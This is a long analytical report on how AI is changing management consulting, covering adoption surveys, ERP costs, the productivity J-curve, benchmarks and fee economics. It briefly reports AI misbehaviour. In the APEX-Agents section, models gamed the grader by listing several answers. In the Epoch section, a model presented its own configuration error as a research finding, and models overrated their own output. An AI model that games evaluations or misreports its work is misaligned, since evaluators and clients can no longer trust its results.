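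Boards could also use AI to check on their own managers. A manager who writes the prompt can steer the answer, much as he can steer a consultant by choosing the brief, but the board can put its own question to a model, with all the documents attached, for a few dollars. This would give the board some of the objectivity that Canbäck thought clients were buying from consultants. It would be less useful to executives who need to tell shareholders, a court or a trade union that they took professional advice before closing a factory. They will probably keep paying consultants for signed advice.

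## How much outside help firms have needed to adopt technology

A client that hires consultants for their knowledge of a technology needs them only while the technology is hard to use. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, a computer filled a room, cost more than most companies could afford and needed programmers, whom few companies employed. Many companies therefore paid someone else to do their computing.

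### From service bureaus to in-house computers

Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, argues that companies put off installing a computer until they knew how to run it, even if they had long known what computers could do. He calls this obstacle a knowledge barrier. Companies without the know-how could use a service bureau, which ran its own computer and sold the results. A manufacturer, for example, could post its time sheets to the bureau each week and receive printed payslips without employing anyone who could program.

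Service bureaus, consultants and simpler technology gradually made computing easier to adopt. Adoption then sped up, and companies that had bought computing as a service began to run their own. Attewell bases this account on surveys and field research in the United States.

The history supports both sides of the argument about consultants. Companies needed outside help to use computers at first, and many later stopped needing it for the same work. But companies kept outsourcing some work even after they could do it themselves. ADP, which began as a payroll bureau in 1949, still runs payrolls for many companies that could do the job on a laptop. They presumably pay ADP because payroll is tedious and its rules keep changing.

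Computers became easier to use, but consultancies did not shrink, because personal computers, ERP systems and the internet each gave companies something new to learn.

### What an ERP system costs

The price of the technology itself is often a small part of what a company spends to adopt it. *Intangible Assets* (2002), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, cites a cost breakdown for large companies' enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, with an average start-up cost of $20.5 million.

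| Item | Share of start-up cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Less than 4% | $0.8 million |
| Software licences and development | 16% | $3.3 million |
| Outside and in-house consultants, new procedures and training | About 80% | $16.4 million |
| Time of the company's other employees and managers | Not counted | Not counted |

The figures date from the late 1990s, and they don't separate consultants' fees from training, so consultancies received an unknown part of the 80 per cent. They also leave out the cost of employees' time. If 30 employees earning $100,000 a year had spent half their time on the project for 18 months, their labour would have cost the company another $2.25 million.

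Even free hardware and software would have saved such a company only about a fifth of the start-up cost, so cheaper computers did little to reduce the need for consultants on these projects. AI might do more because it can take over some of the work in the largest cost category.

### The productivity J-curve

This spending also helps explain why companies can wait years for a new technology to pay off. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, a study of mainframes from 1968 to 1983, found that the average computer in use was at most six or seven years behind the best, and that average practice advanced as fast as best practice. Users' economic gains took longer to arrive, so slow delivery of the machines was not the main cause of the wait. This fits the idea of co-invention, since a company could take delivery of a modern computer long before it had reorganised its work around it.

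In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this delay distorts productivity statistics. A company's accountants record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but they mostly record spending on redesigning procedures and training staff as a cost, even though the company will benefit from it for years.

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces €10 million of output a year, or €100,000 per employee. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures, so output falls to €9 million and measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The next year the ten return to their normal work, and the new procedures raise output to €10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 17 per cent that year, although it is only 5 per cent higher than before the redesign. On a graph, the dip and rise look roughly like a J.

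If the accountants had valued the new procedures at the €1 million of output they cost, the first year would have shown no dip. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made a similar correction for the United States by including the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed.

The J-curve is a good reason not to give up on AI projects, or the consultants who work on them, just because profits haven't risen after a few months. But a failed project also starts with high costs and no gains. A consultancy that tells a disappointed client to wait for profits to rise may be right, but the client will struggle to know until it has spent the money.

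Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The method removes differences that stay constant over time. It cannot rule out that businesses that were already improving also took up AI, so the finding is encouraging evidence of gains from AI but does not measure how much AI contributed.

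### Whether outside help replaces a company's own skill

Two studies of earlier technology bear on the separate question of whether a company can hire outsiders instead of having its own experts.

Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein (2008) studied which American workplaces adopted advanced internet applications around 2000. They used location to measure access to outside help, since companies in big cities have more contractors, suppliers and experienced users nearby. A company's own IT resources affected adoption more outside big cities than in them, so outside help could apparently replace some of what a company lacked internally. The result does not show how much of that help came from consultancies, because a city also makes it easier to recruit an engineer or ask a neighbouring company.

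Young Bong Chang and Vijay Gurbaxani (2012) found that companies that outsourced IT became more productive, after adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to outsource. They attributed the gains to the knowledge of the IT services firms. This supports the claim that such firms sell more than cheap labour. But the companies that outsourced may also have been better at choosing which work to hand over, a skill that is hard to adjust for statistically.

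The two studies are compatible. Outside knowledge can be valuable to a client, and is most valuable to one with little of its own. Neither study shows that a company can adopt technology without anyone who understands it, and recent figures on data analysis suggest that few try. In Finland, 51 per cent of companies analyse data, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Employees do the analysis in 43 per cent of companies, and outsiders do it in 23 per cent, so about 15 per cent use both, 28 per cent use only their own staff, and 8 per cent use only outsiders.

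The balance is similar in Cyprus, where 33.7 per cent of companies use their own employees for data analysis and 16 per cent use outside specialists, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises boost high speed connectivity and expand use of AI* (2025). This roughly matches Attewell's history, since data analysis is a more mature technology than generative AI and companies more often do it in-house, though many still pay outsiders.

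### Ready-made, home-made or made by someone else

National statistics offices have the best information on how companies obtain AI, because they ask thousands of companies the same questions. Spain's office, INE, publishes the most useful breakdown by company size, apparently for 2025. About 21 per cent of Spanish companies with at least ten employees used AI. The table shows how those companies obtained it, and a company could give more than one answer.

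| How AI users obtained AI, Spain | 10–49 employees | 50–249 employees | 250 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it ready to use | 49% | 54% | 68% | 52% |
| Hired outside providers to develop or modify it | 23% | 31% | 44% | 27% |
| Had their own staff develop it | 14% | 21% | 34% | 17% |
| Had their own staff modify open-source software | 15% | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| Had their own staff modify commercial software | 12% | 19% | 32% | 16% |

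Firms of every size adopt AI by far most often by buying a finished product. In Attewell's terms, simplification is doing more to spread AI than service providers are. A small estate agent that wants help with its advertisements can subscribe to a chatbot, which leaves little for a consultant to install.

Large companies have the most skilled staff of their own and are also the most likely to hire outside providers. This may not show that outside help and internal skill go together, because large companies also have more AI projects, and may buy one tool, build another and hire a contractor for a third. The large companies gave about two answers each on average, while the small ones gave little more than one. Outside providers were 1.7 times as common as in-house development among small users but only 1.3 times as common among large ones, so large companies do rely somewhat more on their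 own staff.

"Outside providers" can mean a large consultancy, a local software firm, a freelance programmer or the engineers of an AI developer. The Spanish figures are therefore an upper limit on how many users had a *consultancy* build or modify their AI, but they may leave out consultancies' other work, such as advising on which product to buy or training people to use it.

Older surveys suggest that AI users once relied more on this kind of help. Ipsos' *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, carried out in 2020, found that 38 per cent hired outside providers to develop AI. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports the same share from its 2021 survey, with 53 per cent among large companies and 34 per cent among small ones. All three Eurostat figures are about ten points higher than Spain's recent ones.

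Comparing Spain with the whole EU is risky, although Spain is close to the average. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts AI use across the EU at 20 per cent of companies in 2025. The kind of AI companies use has also changed. In 2021 only 1 per cent of EU companies used AI that generated text or speech, and many others must have needed someone to build a system trained on their own data, which fewer companies need now.

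The number of companies hiring outsiders can grow even as the share of users who hire them falls. In 2021 about 8 per cent of EU companies used AI and 38 per cent of those used outside providers, which comes to 3 per cent of all companies. The Spanish figures imply nearly 6 per cent. For large companies the same calculation gives 15 per cent for the EU in 2021 and 26 per cent for Spain more recently. So the typical user may depend less on outsiders even though the market for their help has grown, as it did when earlier technologies spread. None of these surveys records what the companies paid, and outside providers could have more clients but less work overall if each project is much smaller.

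In-house development has become less common among Spanish users too. Two earlier INE surveys found that 25.5 and 25.7 per cent of them had AI developed by their own employees, compared with 17 per cent now. Companies that were slower to adopt AI probably had fewer programmers and chose simpler products. Smaller companies mostly buy something that already works, so the evidence on them so far fits neither a great need for consultants nor a general move to building AI in-house.

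### How many companies lack the expertise

Official surveys support consultancies' claim that lack of expertise is the main obstacle to using AI, but the share of companies reporting it depends on which ones are counted. In Spain, 81 per cent of the companies counted gave lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, compared with 54 per cent for privacy concerns, 53 per cent for unclear legal consequences and 48 per cent for cost. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that across the EU in 2025, only 10.5 per cent of companies with 50 to 249 employees and 10.3 per cent of larger ones gave lack of expertise as a reason.

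The two figures are consistent because their denominators differ. *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*, from Bulgaria's statistics office (NSI), reports that only 5.6 per cent of Bulgarian companies that did not use AI had considered doing so, and that 72.7 per cent of those that had considered it lacked the expertise. 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025* reports that Italy's figure of over 60 per cent also covers only companies that had looked into AI without adopting it. The Spanish figure of 81 per cent appears to have the same base.

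Among Spanish companies with 50 to 249 employees, 15.8 per cent had considered AI, and 75.7 per cent of those asked about obstacles cited a lack of expertise. Together, these figures imply that 12 per cent of all companies of that size had considered AI and saw expertise as an obstacle, which is close to the EU figure. The same calculation gives just under 10 per cent for large Spanish companies.

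Roughly one medium-sized or large company in ten, then, has considered AI and been held back partly by a lack of skill. That is a useful pool of potential clients, but a far smaller one than "81 per cent" suggests. The one-in-ten estimate leaves out companies that already use AI and want to do something harder with it, like BBVA when its credit-risk tool stalled. These may be better prospects for a consultancy than companies that have yet to start. Markeviciute's breakdown hints at this. Lack of expertise is a more common complaint in Denmark and Finland, which lead Europe in adopting AI, than in the EU as a whole, perhaps because companies discover what they don't know only when they get serious about a project.

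AI adoption has risen much faster than the supply of experts could have. In Finland the share of companies using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55 per cent. In Germany it rose from 26 to 37 per cent, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Italy it doubled in 2025. Many of these companies must have begun with the staff they had.

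Starting to use AI may be easier than reorganising around it, however. These surveys count any company that uses at least one AI technology, so a ten-person firm that uses AI to make pictures for its website counts as much as a bank that has automated its loan checks. The growth is strong evidence that companies need little help to start using AI, but weak evidence about how much help they need to reorganise around it.

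Smaller companies still use AI less than larger ones. In Spain, 18 per cent of companies with 10 to 49 employees use it, compared with 58 per cent of those with at least 250. In the United States, Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives about 37 per cent for businesses with at least 250 employees and less than 20 per cent for those with four or fewer. Small companies that can't afford a consultancy may find cheaper help at a chamber of commerce. Colajanni's study includes examples of chambers that help members find uses for AI and train their staff. The study's approval is to be expected, since its publisher, Eurochambres, represents those chambers. Even so, a local course is a more realistic choice than Accenture for a bakery with 15 employees.

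### MIT's comparison of buying and building

None of these surveys shows whether companies that get outside help succeed more often. The most widely quoted evidence on that comes from a report by Project NANDA at MIT. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI projects done with external partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for tools that companies built themselves.

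The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all in the first half of 2025. They define an external partnership as buying a tool from a supplier and developing it further together. Their result therefore supports using software suppliers, including those with forward-deployed engineers, more than it supports using consultancies.

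It isn't clear what the 67 and 33 per cent measure. The text presents them as success rates, but the table gives 66 and 33 per cent as shares of all deployments. Suppose companies try 30 partnerships and 60 internal builds. If 67 per cent of the partnerships and 33 per cent of the internal builds succeed, each route produces 20 deployments, half of the total. If partnerships instead account for two thirds of all deployments, say 20 of 30 deployments, their success rate is still 67 per cent, but that of internal builds is only 17 per cent (10 out of 60).

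To tell which reading is right, we would need to know how many projects of each kind companies attempted. Challapally and colleagues say they saw far more internal builds than partnerships but lack precise data on the totals. Partnerships did better on either reading of this example, so they may well do better overall, but the "twice as likely" figure that people quote is much less certain.

Even a precise figure would not show that partners caused the success. Companies may give suppliers the projects with an obvious solution, such as summarising calls, and build their own tools when nobody sells what they need. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the companies choosing partnerships may also differ in skill and appetite for risk. They had too little data to draw conclusions about teams that combine a company's own engineers with an outside supplier, the arrangement BBVA used and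 perhaps the most interesting one for this question.

### Where the "95 per cent" comes from

*The GenAI Divide* is better known for the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI projects fail, the figure that Costa's six-stage model of AI projects reproduces. It comes from a count of how far organisations got with AI tools made for a specific task. Some 60 per cent had investigated such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had successfully put one to use. The other 95 per cent include the 40 per cent that never investigated a tool and the 40 per cent that investigated but didn't run a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, a failure rate of 75 per cent, which is still poor.

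The standard for success was also demanding, and it varied. For the 5 per cent figure, users or executives had to say that the tool had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. According to the appendix, success meant deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. If the J-curve is right, six months is early to expect returns from tools that require a company to change its procedures. The report also states that 95 per cent of organisations got "zero return", although by the same count 40 per cent had successfully adopted general tools such as ChatGPT.

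The numbers are also very small. If the 5 per cent refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even if the researchers had picked the 52 at random and found three successes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent. They instead interviewed organisations that were willing to talk, and they warn that the sample may not represent the wider market. The 5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with their finding that partnerships succeed 67 per cent of the time and internal builds 33 per cent. Any mixture of the two would succeed at least 33 per cent of the time, so the two results must use different definitions or count different projects.

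Press reports made the 95% failure figure look more certain than it was. Fortune (2025) described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, around two to three times the numbers in the report, and treated success as rapid revenue growth. Investors then read the report as a judgment on AI as a whole. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) said this was not quite what the research had found.

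Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it has a stake in the findings. Its report attributes failures mainly to tools that don't remember or learn, and lists NANDA among the technologies that will fix this. Nobody seems to have published a better comparison of partnerships and internal builds in 2026. The official surveys are much larger (Eurostat's covered 148,000 companies in 2021), but they don't measure whether the AI was worth having.

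Some of the interviews suggest that firms already working for a client have an advantage. A head of procurement at a large consumer goods company said the company would rather wait for its existing outsourcing partner to add AI than switch to an unknown supplier, because the partner already understood its policies and processes. Such loyalty should give consultancies and managed services firms some time to adapt.

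The companies that gained most from AI often did so by paying outside firms less. Challapally and colleagues describe savings of $2 million to $10 million a year from ending contracts for customer service and document processing, and a 30 per cent cut in spending on outside creative work. Some companies replaced "expensive consultants" with their own staff using AI. In most of these cases, the company kept its own employees. The cases are anonymous and the report doesn't say how many there were, so they show that such savings are possible but not how common they are.

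## How well AI does consultants' work

Companies that replace consultants with their own staff and AI are assuming that the AI will do the work about as well as the consultants did. In 2023 that assumption would have been wrong for some ordinary tasks. By late 2026 it seems sound for tasks that somebody has already defined, but much less certain for whole projects.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

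In the best-known experiment on consultants and AI, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

The consultants did two kinds of work. The first was a set of 18 short creative and analytical tasks, such as thinking up ideas, dividing a market into segments and writing persuasively. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reports that consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of over 40 per cent higher quality. The second was a business case that required them to combine interviews with figures from a spreadsheet. *Harnessing Abundance* reports that consultants with AI were 19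 per cent less likely to reach the correct answer on this case.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues described AI's abilities as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that AI could do one task well and fail at another that looked no harder. This was a danger for consultancies because their staff couldn't tell which tasks AI would fail at. Groups using AI also produced less varied ideas, which supports the worry that clients using the same model will get much the same advice.

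The experiment is now dated as a guide to what AI can do, because it tested GPT-4, which mostly answered questions in a chat window. Today's agents can open a spreadsheet, run a calculation and compare the result with interview notes, and they do well on tests of this kind of work. However, they still give wrong answers that sound convincing.

### Five hundred professionals and thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured how much more people get done as AI models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and screened out about 90 per cent of applicants. Nearly half of those who remained had at least five years' experience in their field.

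Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 models from different years. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a company's expansion, assessing suppliers' contracts and making slides. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

People with AI earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute, about what they would have earned by finishing each task in 55 per cent of the time. Their average grade also rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

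Each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by about 8 per cent, or two minutes from a task of 25 minutes. At that rate, halving the time would take more than eight years. That estimate may be too high, because Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the apparent yearly gain could therefore come from having any AI model, rather than a newer one.

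The gains were much larger for analysis and writing than for what Merali calls "agentic" tasks, which involve several steps in other software. One such task was to make a project timeline in a spreadsheet and email it.

| Effect of AI | Analysis and writing | Tasks with several steps in other software |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per minute, including bonuses | Up $1.58 | Up $0.34, not statistically significant |
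| Grade out of 7 | Up 0.82 | Up 0.27, not statistically significant |
| Time per task, for each year of model progress | Down 10.7% | Down 4.8%, not statistically significant |

The weak results for agentic tasks probably reflect the experiment's set-up more than the limits of AI. Participants had an ordinary chatbot with little access to other software, so they still had to build the timeline themselves. Merali warns that the results may understate what AI could do even in 2025. Agents that operate the software directly are now common, so neither the 4.8 per cent nor the overall 8 per cent is a good basis for forecasting their effect on consulting.

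Merali's results on quality are less favorable to consultancies. On the analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. The models' unedited answers scored from around 3.3 for the weakest model to over 6 for the best, so people improved the weak models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

In this experiment, people with the best models would have earned more by handing in the AI's answer unchanged, although consultancies argue that clients need their people to check and improve what AI produces. Some participants may not have recognised how good the answer was, or they may have asked the model narrower questions than the full task Merali gave it. The experiment also gave experienced people little chance to use what they know about a particular client. A partner who has worked with an insurer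 for ten years might well improve a report that someone new to the client would make worse, but consultancies would need to demonstrate that.

### APEX-Agents

AI agents can now complete many tasks by themselves, so several organisations test them without human help. The test closest to consulting is APEX-Agents, which covers management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. It was made by Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers. Each agent receives a question along with files, emails and software, much of it irrelevant to the task, as in a real office.

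Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* gives a sample task about a company called Brightpath. From a chart of market shares and a set of customer data, the agent has to work out:

- how much revenue Brightpath would earn from small accounting firms if it reached its target share of them
- how far its share of large consulting firms is from the target, in percentage points rounded down
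- how much revenue it is missing from mid-sized IT companies, to the nearest dollar

Another AI model marks each agent's work against about four yes-or-no criteria per task, which a professional wrote in advance. An agent that answers 4.8 points when the correct answer is 4 fails the criterion for that figure.

AI agents' scores have risen quickly. In January 2026 the best agent completed 24.0 per cent of tasks across consulting, banking and law on its first attempt, according to Rothman, Burstein and colleagues (2026). In September the best agent completed 80.0 per cent of the consulting tasks. By mid-November the top consulting score in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* was 95.3 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The top scores were lower in banking (86.9 per cent) and law (76.7 per cent).

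However, the test changed during the year. In July Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers, because the marking only checked whether the right one was there. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe giving such answers zero and rewriting the tasks so that the files always pointed to a single correct answer. The clearer tasks raised scores overall. The November figures probably also include partial credit, which added about five points to the leading model's score in September.

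But most of the progress seems real. In September an older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 19.7 per cent of the revised consulting tasks, about a quarter as many as the best model.

The agents are less reliable than their scores suggest. Bennett and colleagues ran each task four times, and in September even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, got only 56.3 per cent of tasks right all four times. Sometimes an agent found the instruction it needed in the emails on one attempt at a task and never searched them on another. A manager who receives one answer can't tell whether the agent searched the emails.

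### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval is one of two other tests that compare AI's work with a professional's. It covers 44 occupations, and experts say whether they prefer the AI's version or the human's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary material, apart from what the AI can find online. In one task, the AI prepares a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker.

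The Remote Labor Index (Diamond, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The index's latest score in the table comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest scores for the other two benchmarks come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

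| Test | Average time a person needs | Earlier top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, all three professions | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) | 84.2% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) | 88.3% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (2026, for a model released before September) |

The two GDPval scores are not strictly comparable, because Mercor ran the later test, on 213 public tasks, and may have scored it differently. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 75.8 per cent on Mercor's extended version with 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have learned from the public ones during training. Either way, 88.3 per cent probably overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar work.

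The Remote Labor Index shows that AI still fails at much of the work people do on computers, but it is weak evidence about consulting. Most of its projects are visual, such as animating a pair of earphones or designing the interior of a flat. Brand and Burnham also suspect that early results understated what models could do, since agents at first had only an hour per project and couldn't run standard programs such as Photoshop. The index's projects are more visual and much longer than APEX-Agents' tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from length.

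### What an imperfect agent saves

An agent that makes mistakes can still save a consultancy a lot of work, provided that someone can check its answers quickly. If a person redoes every wrong answer from scratch, then:

human time per task = time to check + share of answers that are wrong × time to redo one

Suppose an analyst needs two hours for a task, a manager needs 20 minutes to check an agent's answer, and the analyst redoes the task if the answer is wrong. If 20 per cent of the answers are wrong, the average task takes 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 44 minutes of human time. If 5 per cent are wrong, it takes 26 minutes. Using the less accurate agent saves 76 minutes per task, and the more accurate one saves only 18 more, so moving from September's scores to November's matters less than starting to use an agent.

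Slow checking removes most of the gain. When the manager has to rebuild the whole calculation to trust it, which takes 90 minutes, the average task takes 114 minutes if 20 per cent of answers are wrong and 96 minutes if 5 per cent are. The formula also holds only if the manager catches every mistake. Deloitte delivered the report that led to its refund in Australia before anyone had caught all the mistakes in it.

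The savings should be largest where mistakes are easy to spot. The engineers who rewrote Bun and GitHub's software had automated tests to check the agents' code. A consultant has no equally good way to check a market forecast, and may have to read the sources to judge whether it makes sense.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress, tests models more strictly. It gives them tasks that its own staff do, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met that standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

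Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A client comparing only their published benchmarks could therefore have missed a large difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and have trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting a model check its own work.

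*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A junior consultant could make the same mistake by treating gaps in a badly designed customer survey as a finding about customers, and the error would not be visible in the resulting slide.

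No model passed any task, but two limits of the test make this result less damning. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI can do tends to leave the ones it fails. Most managers also send back a junior's first draft, and the test did not measure how often Epoch's own employees would meet the standard without a colleague's comments.

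The results are also changing quickly. In February Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, gave AI three pieces of work, and it failed all of them. In October the best models averaged 65 per cent on the larger set of tasks. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, the best average rose by 17 points in about three weeks, when it tested a newer version of Claude.

Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that models that meet 65 per cent of the criteria may be less than 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement. Epoch is a single organisation and does not have to persuade clients as consultants do, but its work is probably a better guide to consulting than the animations in the Remote Labor Index.

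### From tasks to jobs

Answering the Brightpath question would be a small part of a consultant's work for such a company. Its chief executive would more likely ask why sales are falling. The consultant would have to decide whether to look into market share, and get the customer data from a sales department that might not want to share it. Then somebody would have to persuade the head of sales to give up a favourite group of customers. In APEX-Agents, someone has already chosen the question and collected the files, and nobody has to act on the answer.

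Brand and Burnham note that in all three tests in the table, an agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result, without the usual discussion of what the client wants. They expect agents that score well to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. This seems right for an individual job, but a consultancy may then need fewer people.

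Some of the difference between tasks and whole projects is measurable, and AI does not fail equally at all of it.

APEX-Agents tests whether AI can find information nobody mentioned, because some instructions are in old emails or spreadsheets. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93.1 per cent of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so on only about 15 per cent. Kimi K3 did much better when it searched them, so its weakness was partly a failure to search. Developers can probably correct that with training.

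Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice what a client should have asked, using 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't warn her, as a good tax adviser would have, that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027. Surge AI sells training data and expert work to AI developers, so it benefits from finding such weaknesses, but the omission is easy to verify.

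**Open-ended research.** On DeepResearch Bench II, agents receive a broad brief based on a published review article and have to find the article's conclusions without reading it. Mercor reports a top score of 56.1 per cent in November, far below the scores for APEX-Agents. A market study is more like such a brief than like the Brightpath task. Agents may have lost some marks for reaching different but reasonable conclusions.

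**Negotiating.** In RedlineBench, agents negotiate changes to a contract over four alternating turns. The best score in November was 49.5 per cent. A quarrel between two sales directors may be harder to settle, because their disagreement may not be written down as it is in a contract.

Claims about other parts of the job mostly lack evidence. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that GDPval leaves out meetings and the slow building of trust with clients. OpenAI also says that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down. Both are surely right, but neither measures how much of the work this is or whether AI could help with it. Mercor, which sells senior consultants' expertise, says these consultants still outperform agents on complex client deliverables, but it does not give the consultants' scores on the same tasks.

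None of these tests measures whether an agent can get a reluctant department to release its data, or whether a board is less willing to act on a recommendation from AI than on the same one from McKinsey. The consultancies' case depends heavily on the answers. People may plausibly remain better at this work, especially where a client wants protection from blame for a decision. But its absence from the tests is not evidence that AI can't do it, because persuasion is hard to grade and would be missing from most benchmarks even if AI were good at it.

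Researchers could learn more from a randomised trial than from another benchmark. They could repeat the Mexican experiment with three groups of businesses, giving one a consultant, another an AI agent and the third a consultant who uses AI, and compare their productivity a year or two later. This would measure whether the advice had any effect, which depends partly on whether the businesses followed it. The main difficulty is that the AI would be several versions out of date by the time the results arrived.

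## Who keeps the savings: fees, prices and the amount of work

When AI lets a consultancy finish a project in fewer hours, either the client pays less or the consultancy earns more for each hour. This depends at first on the type of fee, and later on how hard the client bargains. Clients who pay less may also buy more projects, which could restore some of the work consultants lost.

### One project with half the junior hours

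Suppose a project takes 2,100 hours. The margin in the table is what the consultancy has left after paying the people on the project, but before paying for offices, sales and other overheads.

| Staff | Hours | Billed per hour | Cost per hour | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 100 | $900 | $400 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Managers | 400 | $500 | $180 | $200,000 | $128,000 |
| Juniors | 1,600 | $300 | $70 | $480,000 | $368,000 |
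| Total | 2,100 | | | $770,000 | $546,000 |

Juniors bring in two thirds of the margin.

If AI halves the junior hours and the consultancy keeps billing by the hour at the same rates, revenue falls to $530,000 and the margin falls by a third, to $362,000. This margin assumes the firm can find the juniors other work or employ fewer of them. If it has to keep paying them for the hours it no longer needs, the margin is $306,000.

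With a fixed fee of $770,000, the client pays the same as before until the next contract, and the margin rises to $602,000.

| After AI halves the junior hours | Client pays | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, not yet renegotiated | $770,000 | $602,000 |
| Fixed fee, reduced by the consultancy's cost saving | $714,000 | $546,000 |
| Fixed fee, reduced by 10% | $693,000 | $525,000 |
| Fixed fee, reduced by 19% | $623,700 | $455,700 |
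| Hourly billing at the old rates | $530,000 | $362,000 |

In economics, pass-through is the share of a supplier's cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price. Juniors are cheap to employ, so the consultancy saves only $56,000 here, and passing on all of it would cut the fee by just 7 per cent. Under hourly billing, the fee falls by $240,000, more than four times the saving. A client who hears that AI has halved the junior work may therefore expect to pay around $530,000, but the consultancy makes less profit than before at any price below $714,000. The cost of the AI itself would widen this gap.

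The consultancy could try to raise its rates instead. To earn the old margin under hourly billing, it would have to charge $530 an hour for a junior, more than it charges for a manager. It could also sell more projects, but it would need about three to earn what it used to earn from two, and its partners would have to work 50% more hours.

### Clients ask for a share

In 2025 PwC cut some of its prices after clients noticed it was using AI to work faster. PwC's chief AI officer, Dan Priest, recalled clients saying "We want our fair share of those efficiencies", according to Scottish Financial News' *PwC cuts fees as clients demand share of AI savings*. By August 2026 The Irish Times was reporting that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four.

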